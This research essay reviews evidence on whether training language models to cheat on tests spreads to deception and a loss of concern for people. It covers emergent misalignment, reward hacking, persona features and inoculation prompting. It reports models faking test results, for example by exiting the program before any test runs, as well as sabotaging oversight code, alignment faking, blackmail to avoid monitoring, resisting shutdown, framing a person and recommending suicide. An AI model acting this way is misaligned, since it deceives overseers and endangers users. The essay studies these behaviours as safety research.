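Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, measured how traits are linked in text without asking anyone to rate a person. They used DeBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and 435 adjectives from an earlier Big Five study. For each adjective, they gave the model a sentence in which the speaker's friends describe his or her personality with two missing words followed by that adjective. The model represents each missing word as a list of 1,024 numbers, which encode what sort of word would fit. Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists for each adjective, then correlated the averages for every pair of adjectives. Two adjectives correlate strongly if similar words would fit beside them.

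They compared these correlations with 899 sets of ratings that people had given of themselves or of someone they knew. Three-quarters of the pairs of adjectives had the same sign in both. The adjectives with the highest loadings on the model's first component, the dimension that captures the most variation, were these:

| Adjective | Loading on the first component |
|---|---|
| Amiable | .83 |
| Sincere | .81 |
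| Generous | .80 |
| Genial, kind, trustful | .78 |
| Intelligent | .77 |
| Courteous | .76 |

The loadings on the five published components imply a correlation of about .71 between "sincere" and "kind", and .74 between "sincere" and "generous". In the questionnaire data, Honesty-Humility and empathic concern correlated at only .41.

But the loadings also imply a correlation of .61 between "kind" and "intelligent", which few people would consider similar qualities. The first component therefore seems to partly reflect general approval. People who write references or obituaries list virtues together, so the same words fit beside "kind" and "intelligent" whether or not kind people are more intelligent. This is much like a halo effect, and it probably inflates the link between sincerity and kindness too.

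Correlations between adjectives were generally stronger in the model, averaging .248 in absolute value, compared with .086 in the ratings. Cutler and Condon attribute this to noise in the ratings. If noise explained the whole gap, only about 35% of the variation in a typical rating would be reliable (.086 divided by .248), which seems low even for a one-word question. The two correlations are also not strictly comparable, since one is calculated across raters and the other across the model's internal numbers.

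Cutler and Condon recovered only three components well, which roughly match Big Five Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness. Honesty did not form its own component, although it is a separate factor in the HEXACO. The result held for most of the eight sentences they tried and for the larger of their 18 models. The exceptions included a model trained to detect abusive comments, which recovered only one component, so further training can apparently reduce the differences between good traits in a model. All of these models are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may separate honesty from kindness better.

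### Heroes and villains

Much of the text about character in a model's training data is fiction, where the writer decides which traits go together. Volunteers on a personality website have rated 2,000 characters from books, films and television on hundreds of scales, such as "cruel" to "kind". *Ousiometrics* (2021) summarizes the main dimensions of these ratings. One dimension, labeled Angel–Demon, runs from "safe", "pure", "virtuous" and "humble" to "dangerous", "depraved", "corrupt" and "arrogant". In fiction, then, corruption and danger to others fall on the same dimension. Power and competence fall on a different one, so a villain can be as capable as a hero.

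Each volunteer rated only about 20 random pairings of character and scale, so most people who rated a character's honesty did not rate that character's kindness. The link therefore can't come from one rater's general impression of a character, but it can come from an impression that all readers share.

Geng and colleagues compared these ratings with the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For each pair of 385 traits, they calculated how strongly the two traits correlated across the characters and how similarly the model represented them. The two sets of figures correlated at .77, or .71 with near-synonyms excluded, which is strong evidence that the model has learned readers' general sense of which traits go together. But this correlation summarizes nearly 74,000 pairs, so it doesn't show how closely the model links honesty and kindness.

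The link may be weaker for some kinds of honesty. The model's largest dimension was intellectual competence, and its second largest was warmth. The scales from "factual" to "exaggerating" and from "knowledgeable" to "ignorant" both loaded heavily on competence, while the scale from "cruel" to "kind" loaded on warmth. Such a model might therefore associate a coder who fakes a test result with sloppiness rather than cruelty.

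### Giving models personality questionnaires

Researchers have also given models the questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Greg Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) gave several models Big Five questionnaires and found that the answers could be reliable and that prompts could shift them. More recent work, including *Measure what Matters* (2025), uses the HEXACO because it has a factor for honesty. *Measure what Matters* also proposes situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and ask what to do.

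Measuring a correlation between traits requires many profiles, and one model's answers make up only one, so researchers can have the model simulate many people. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) does this to recreate the HEXACO research. Correlations from such a study would show which traits the model associates with each other in people. They are relevant to what the model might infer about its own character, but they don't measure that character.

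The Honesty-Humility statements are poorly suited to language models. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper on controlling models' behavior, scores models on these statements, which include wanting to be seen in a very expensive car and being tempted by stolen goods when short of money. A model that disagrees with them has not resisted temptation, because it can't be short of money. It may be giving the answer a well-behaved assistant would give.

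Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 traits, one per conversation, so that a model could not make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones. Even so, the self-ratings of the closed commercial models closely followed the links between traits in fictional characters. The characters that best matched these models included Data, the android in *Star Trek*. The open models' self-ratings were noisier and sometimes contradictory.

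However, the models' conduct did not always match their self-ratings. Prama and colleagues note that models that rate themselves as precise also make up facts, and that flattery complicates their claims to be kind. Developers also ask for several virtues at once. For example, Prama and colleagues found that kindness and honesty were among the most frequent traits in Anthropic's published principles for Claude. An assistant may therefore claim both traits because its developer trained it to have both, rather than because they go together in text.

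### Trait directions inside a model

Self-reports are less necessary if researchers can find a trait in a model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced "persona vectors" for this purpose. A persona vector is a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait. Geng and colleagues adapted the method as follows:

1. Write scenarios in which people at opposite ends of a trait would act differently, such as a kind person and a cruel one.
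2. Have the model answer each scenario in both roles, and discard answers that don't clearly express the trait.
3. Record the model's internal activity during each answer, at one layer of the network. In Qwen, this is a list of 3,584 numbers.
4. Average the lists for the kind answers, average the lists for the cruel answers, and subtract one average from the other.

The resulting direction points from kind to cruel. Researchers can add it to the model's activity to make answers crueler, or measure how far the activity already leans that way. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found such directions for traits including "evil" and sycophancy, and showed that both prompts and training can move a model along them. The direction for "evil" broke down into narrower concepts, such as psychological manipulation and insults, so it combined deceit with unkindness.

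The usual measure of overlap between two directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Results for ordinary personality traits conflict. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlap between some traits, including agreeableness and openness, and forcing all the directions apart made them much less effective at changing behavior. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found overlap between extraversion and openness, and *PERSONA* (2026) found it between "nervous" and "careless", probably because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive. But *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), which used regression to find its directions, reports that those for the Big Five were nearly at right angles.

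Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Subtracting averages captures everything that differs between kind and cruel answers, including a hostile tone that dishonest answers might share. Regression can leave out whatever doesn't help identify the trait.

Overlap can also come from the prompts. Geng and colleagues found that Qwen often did not act out a bad trait when they named only the trait, so they also named a character known for it, such as the schemer Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". Baelish is also ruthless, so a direction based on characters like him may include some ruthlessness. On a smaller set of 220 traits, the match with human ratings fell from .78 to .64 when they left the names out. A test of whether deceit and cruelty overlap in a model should therefore find both directions without naming characters known for either trait.

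### What one cheat implies

A simple example shows how much the strength of the link could matter. Suppose that half of all characters are honest and half are caring, and that the correlation between the two is φ (the usual symbol when both traits are yes-or-no). The share of characters who are both honest and caring is then (1 + φ)/4. The share who are dishonest but caring is (1 − φ)/4. Here are the numbers for 200 characters:

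| Type of character | φ = .3 | φ = .8 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and caring | 65 | 90 |
| Honest but not caring | 35 | 10 |
| Dishonest but caring | 35 | 10 |
| Dishonest and not caring | 65 | 90 |

Now suppose that a character cheats, and that only dishonest characters do. The chance that this character is caring is the share who are dishonest but caring, divided by the half who are dishonest:

chance of caring = (1 − φ)/2

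The probability falls from 50% before the cheating to 35% if φ is .3 and to 10% if φ is .8. More cheating would not lower it further, because the first instance already established that the character is dishonest.

In reality, honest characters sometimes cheat too. If dishonest characters cheat with probability *d* and honest ones with probability *h*, and caring makes no further difference, the formula becomes:

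chance of caring = 1/2 − (φ/2) × (*d* − *h*)/(*d* + *h*)

The chance of caring is about 43% for the weaker correlation and 30% for the stronger one when *d* is 60% and *h* is 20%. If everyone understands that the cheating is permitted, honest characters should be as willing to do it as dishonest ones. Then *d* equals *h*, the last term disappears and the chance stays at 50%. This is the reasoning behind inoculation prompting. Permission could also work only partly. If 60% of dishonest characters but only 40% of honest ones would cheat when permitted, cheating is still evidence of dishonesty, and the chance of caring falls to 42% with φ at .8.

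If both traits follow bell curves and are split at the median, the correlation of .41 from people's questionnaires means that about 37% of the less honest half are in the more caring half. With the figure of .71 from word associations in text, the share is about 25%. That second share is probably too low, because much of the word association seems to reflect general approval.

### Whether training works like inference

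The example assumes that training on an answer has the same effect as learning that the character gave it. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this idea, in which training only changes the probability the model assigns to each possible character, and find it somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the model had typically given the two outcomes about equal chances. If it were still only predicting what the user would write next, there would be no reason for those chances to change.

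On the inference account, the model also has more evidence about the Assistant than about a character picked at random, because its developer has trained it on many kind answers. Those answers could keep its estimate of the Assistant's kindness high even after it learns to cheat, particularly if the training that teaches it to cheat also includes kind answers.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. When they trained all the layers of a model, the rate on a new topic depended on the rate on the trained topic in much the same way across models and settings. This fits the inference account fairly well, since models that have read similar text should draw similar conclusions. But the unsafe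 advice generally spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. The examples were the same in both cases and implied the same character, so how far bad conduct spreads must also depend on which layers are trained. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

Their study is about one trait on different topics, so it is closer to the consistency claim than to a link between honesty and kindness. The effect of layers on that link could be larger or smaller.

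A model might also learn to play different characters in different situations. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that neither character is dishonest. Similarly, a model trained on broken tests could learn to play a cheating programmer when it sees a test suite and its usual Assistant the rest of the time. It would then stay kind in conversation even if text links honesty and kindness tightly, and any loss of concern for others might appear only in its programming work.

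## Experiments that train language models to cheat

Several teams have trained language models to cheat or to write bad code, and then checked how else the models changed. Many of the models became more deceptive, and some also became hostile to people. But deceit can spread without hostility. When OpenAI researchers measured deceit and malice separately, models that had learned to fake test results deceived more often but showed no malice. Hardly any experiments have measured indifference to people, though the human evidence suggests looking for that change first.

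### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, another model judged about 20% of its answers to be misaligned, and none of the original GPT-4o's. The trained model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

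In a comparison condition, the users asked for insecure code and explained that they needed it for teaching. The training answers contained the same code, but the resulting model almost never gave misaligned answers. So the code alone did not make GPT-4o hostile. Hiding the security flaws from users who hadn't asked for them seems to have mattered.

Hiding a security hole is dishonest and also exposes the user to attack, so GPT-4o may have learned disregard for people directly from the data rather than as a side effect of learning dishonesty. Much of the later work has the same problem because it trains models on bad medical or financial advice that could hurt anyone who follows it.

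Training that is neither dishonest nor harmful can also make a model hostile. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which did not happen after training on popular tastes. So hostility after training in dishonesty does not by itself show a special link between honesty and kindness.

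### Cheating on harmless tasks

A better test is to train the model on cheating that hurts nobody. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of gaming the grading method on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on these examples. The models then cheated in new settings. In a minority of its answers, GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands or tried to avoid being shut down.

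Encouraging murder clearly shows a lack of concern for others, but nothing in the training examples hurt anyone. This is some of the best evidence for the spillover claim, although not every model Taylor and colleagues trained became misaligned in these wider ways.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got a different result with models that cheated on programming tests. They trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 answers that altered, skipped or special-cased the tests. They also examined a version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat about 80% of the time because its grader didn't detect the cheating. A copy trained on the same kind of tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated. The cheating models and their honest counterparts all scored 0% on misalignment, which the researchers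 defined as showing malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts.

The cheating models became more deceptive. When a question required a tool they didn't have, they more often gave a confident answer anyway. They were also more likely to remove safety checks when this would make a system run more efficiently. GPT-4o, but not o3-mini, made up more answers about events that happened after its training data ended.

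We would expect this pattern if honesty and concern for others were separate in these models. But the 0% covers only malice and wrongdoing. Of the 44 questions in the evaluation, about four came from vulnerable users, such as one who thinks she is pregnant and says the father has stopped answering her. A short, cold reply to her would have counted as aligned, so the models could have become considerably less caring without raising the score.

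The two studies may disagree because their models imitated different examples. Taylor and colleagues included tasks in ordinary language, where cheating shortchanges the person who made the request. Faked programming tests may instead suggest a careless programmer, and at least one small model represents competence and warmth as separate dimensions. The studies also used different scoring rules, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring.

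### Deceit and hostility in eight open models

Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison of different kinds of bad conduct. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, faulty math and incorrect financial advice, and scored eight behaviors separately. Of these behaviors, deception and anti-human sentiment relate most closely to honesty and concern for others.

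They report each change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse. If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before training and 75% afterwards, it has used half of the remaining room, so its score is .50. These are the averages over all the datasets:

| Model | Deception | Anti-human sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | .64 | .46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .45 | .35 |
| Qwen3-8B | .41 | .24 |
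| Gemma-3-12B | .59 | .24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | .58 | .25 |
| Qwen3-32B | .33 | .24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .43 | .07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | .01 | .00 |

Deception rose at least as much as hostility in every model. Part of the difference comes from the scale. The models already deceived in 46% to 70% of their answers, so even a small increase was a large share of the increase still possible. But the scale can't explain the difference in Gemma-4-31B. Its rate of deception rose by roughly 13 to 23 percentage points, while its rate of hostility can't have risen by more than 7.

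Across the eight models, the two columns correlate at about .75. Without Qwen3.8-27B, which the training hardly affected, the correlation is about .50. That figure is rough because it comes from only seven models. Some models are also easier to change than others, which would make the correlation positive even if deceit and hostility had nothing to do with each other.

The hostility score also has a weakness. A refusal counts as good conduct on these questions, so a model that has only become more compliant can look hostile. Domingues and colleagues report refusal rates separately, and these changed by only a few percentage points on average.

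Their results also help interpret other studies, most of which report a single rate based on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues. In these data, that rate accounts for 79% of the variance in hostility but only 28% of the variance in deception. A low rate is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has not become hostile, but the model may still have become much more deceptive. Training on insecure code, which had a dramatic effect on GPT-4o, produced an average rate of zero across these eight models.

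### Cheating learned through reward

A model can learn to cheat by imitating ready-made examples or by discovering that cheating is rewarded. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the second case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They described several cheats to a model, either in its instructions or in synthetic documents added to its training text. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because these cheats would work on them. One cheat ends the program before any test has run, so that the program appears to have succeeded.

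When the model learned to cheat, its behavior also worsened sharply on a range of other tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about malicious goals of its own and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts then restored good behavior in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

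Most of these measures concern deceit or resistance to oversight. Cooperation with harmful people is closer to a measure of concern for others, as is a test in which the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its program will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can then frame someone by fabricating a violation. Doing so would hurt a person for the model's own gain, but it also requires lying, so the test can't separate dishonesty from a lack of concern for others.

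Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, described the possible cheats in the model's instructions, and repeated the training five times. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated nearly every time by the end. Misalignment rose clearly when the cheating began, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

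The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight are ratings of conversations that another model conducted, and the other two are the framing test and a test of whether the model would use blackmail to avoid being monitored. Four of the ratings cover, in general terms, whether the model did something concerning, disappointing or in need of attention. Two are about deceit, and two are about cooperating with harmful instructions or harmful people. The cheating models did worse on most of the ten measures, so the change probably went beyond honesty, but none of the measures tests whether a model cares about someone who needs help.

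Other attempts have had weaker results. An earlier outside replication found misalignment in some models and runs but not others, mostly on the framing and monitoring tests. In 2026, the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned a wide range of cheats from reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks. They also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but showed essentially no new misconduct on tests of character, sabotage or cooperation with harmful people. Both models became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code, so they are capable of it.

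Nobody knows why the results differ. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b had to find the cheats on their own, while the models in the other experiments were given descriptions of them in instructions or documents. Such descriptions may lead a model to treat separate tricks as one kind of bad conduct. A model that practices dozens of different tricks may also learn them as techniques without taking on a particular kind of character.

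### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into a large number of features, each of which tends to correspond to some recognizable theme. Their search had four steps:

1. Record how active each of 2.1 million features is before and after training on bad answers.
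2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose the most.
3. Add each one artificially to the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the misaligned models to see whether they recover.
4. Read the texts that activate the most influential features, to find out what they represent.

The most influential feature responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm and deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. The feature therefore helps cause the misalignment.

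The toxic persona was also more active in the GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on tests than in its honest counterpart, though both scored 0% on misalignment. It was more active still in models trained on bad advice. Learning to cheat may therefore have moved the model slightly toward an unkind character, but not enough to show in its answers.

However, deceit and toxicity only partly shared an internal cause in GPT-4o. Adding the toxic persona made the model sabotage oversight and make up facts more often, but it did not make the model more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed. Adding a separate feature, which responded to conversations in which one character deceives another, did increase those confident answers.

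Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Misaligned training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of the influential features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features of a helpful assistant hold back misalignment.

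### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. That is more complicated than learning to give bad advice in general, because the model has to recognize the topic and change its behavior accordingly. If all the training questions are about medicine, the broad lesson fits them as well as the narrow one does.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned in general, but only by penalizing changes in its behavior on other topics. The generally misaligned version fitted the training data better for the same amount of change to the model, and held up better when they added random noise. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various learning schedules, hoping that one would limit the bad behavior to the training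 topic. None clearly produced a model that learned the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment, which emerged when they rewarded o3-mini for incorrect answers. This training gave the model numerical rewards rather than example answers from which it could pick up a tone or an attitude. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or an "edgy" persona. The researchers suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it.

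Even if broad changes are easier to learn, that doesn't explain which traits change together. Jose and Stastny tested this by creating a new link between cheating and consequentialist ethics, the view that only results matter morally. They wrote about 19,000 synthetic documents that described models that cheat as preferring consequentialism. Learning to cheat did not normally make Llama more consequentialist, but it did when Llama had first been trained on these documents.

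This strongly supports the idea that the links a model has learned from text affect how training on one behavior spreads to others. It also suggests that training a model to cheat would reduce its kindness less if its training text linked honesty and kindness less closely. But existing links may be hard to weaken. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests, and trained Llama on them. Llama then defended cheating even in debates, but when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than it usually does.

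### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting is more effective than those documents. Tan and colleagues demonstrate it with math answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. If each training example begins with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model still learns to use capitals, but it answers in English once the instruction is removed. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training does little to increase the model's general tendency to use it.

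The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, which greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, on the cheating examples from Taylor and colleagues, and on unpopular tastes. The models still learned the behavior they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. An instruction that described the hidden errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. This helps to explain the result of the teaching control in the original experiment, because insecure code is unsurprising when the user has asked for it.

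Inoculation can also work when a model learns by reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model that cheating was acceptable during training, which reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated more than 99% of the time. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that learned to cheat after being told it was acceptable were about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. They note that the earlier outside replication found no measurable benefit, although its models had not become very misaligned in the first place.

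The wording matters because the instruction has to bring out the unwanted trait. In a test with harmless traits such as playfulness and brevity, Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction produced a trait before training, the more it kept the model from learning that trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the bad behavior at all, perhaps because the model refuses. A request to play a villainous advisor worked better than a more direct instruction.

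The protection is also incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still become broadly misaligned when later instructions described it as writing insecure code. The model may therefore still misbehave in situations that resemble its training.

The reduction in misalignment means that cheating by itself does not destroy a model's concern for people. The damage depends largely on what the cheating implies about the model. But these experiments mostly measured misalignment as a whole, so they can't show whether permission to cheat protects honesty and kindness equally.

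### Cheating picked up from teammates

Models can also start cheating without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents were told not to cheat and given programming problems with a faulty test. When the team's shared record contained a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

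Vaid then gave some agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The carry-over therefore depended mostly on the earlier conversation, as we would expect, since the model had not changed.

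Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A hint of permission can therefore increase cheating, even if permission also limits what else the model learns from cheating, as in inoculation prompting. Models differed a great deal, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

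Vaid's second task was also a programming problem, so the experiment shows that cheating on one such problem carried over to another. It did not measure how the agents treated people.

### Persona, reward-seeking or damage

Researchers have at least three explanations for why bad conduct spreads after training, and they have different implications for concern for others.

If training changes the model's persona, the model should misbehave even in casual conversation, where it has nothing to gain. Telling the model during training that cheating is allowed should prevent much of the spread to other misconduct, and features that represent bad characters should become more active. The hostile answers that Betley and colleagues found, the inoculation results and the toxic persona feature fit these predictions.

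A model could instead learn to seek reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how a model can come to treat its evaluator as separate from the task and learn to satisfy the evaluator regardless of what the task requires. We would expect such a model to misbehave mainly where it can see or guess how it will be scored. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b largely behaved this way, but they missed many chances to cheat on unfamiliar tasks. They therefore seem to have learned a set of tricks more than a general drive for reward.

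A reward-seeking model would resemble the people low in Honesty-Humility who were as generous as anyone else when generosity required no sacrifice. To distinguish it from a caring model, researchers need to test it in situations where it would gain by treating a person badly, as the framing test does.

The third possibility is that further training damages the model, and it loses some of its earlier good habits along with other abilities. Wang and colleagues found that brief training on answers written by people, even good answers, could make GPT-4o both incoherent and misaligned. When they kept only models that remained coherent, misalignment fell below 1%. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the model that became most misaligned, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability.

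But damage can't be the main explanation. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and their misalignment barely rose. Inoculation is also hard to explain as protection from damage, since the model trains on the same answers. Still, superficial features of the data can mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after training on only about 40 good answers, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones. Most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

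### Penalizing the objection

All of these experiments train models to cheat or give other bad answers. No published experiment appears to have penalized a coding model specifically for objecting to a faulty test and then measured its concern for people. Ordinary training on broken tests penalizes objections but also rewards cheating, so any change in the model could come from either the penalty or the reward.

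Training a model to break an explicit rule comes somewhat closer. The researchers who trained GPT-OSS-120b also ran a version in which the instructions condemned cheating in the strongest terms but the rewards still favored it. The model briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, without becoming more misaligned elsewhere. It learned to ignore a prohibition, but the experiment didn't test what would happen to a model that loses points for raising a concern of its own.

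Helpful-only models are another near case. Developers train them to answer every request, which penalizes refusals. Wang and colleagues report that a helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on misalignment before any training on cheating or bad advice. In about half of the misaligned answers, the model responded to an ordinary question about a problem in the user's life by recommending suicide and giving instructions. This failure of concern for others is as direct as any in these experiments.

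That failure can't be attributed to the loss of scruples alone, because the training had also taught the model to write cruel insults and explain methods of self-harm. The model may have learned the harmful content directly. Further training on cheating raised its misalignment score, sometimes to as much as three times the original level, but training on harmless answers written by people could do the same.

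Training for helpfulness may also weaken concern for others, even when it involves no cheating or requests for harm. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Brazilek and Seawell (2026) found that standard helpfulness training eroded compassionate values they had earlier instilled in a model, though the amount varied by subject. An experiment on scruples would therefore need a comparison model trained for just as long without the penalty.

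A developer could run an experiment that trains two copies of the same model on the same broken tests. Neither copy would earn points for faking a result, but one would lose points whenever it said a test was wrong. The developer could then compare how the two copies respond to a user in distress and whether they would harm someone for a higher score.
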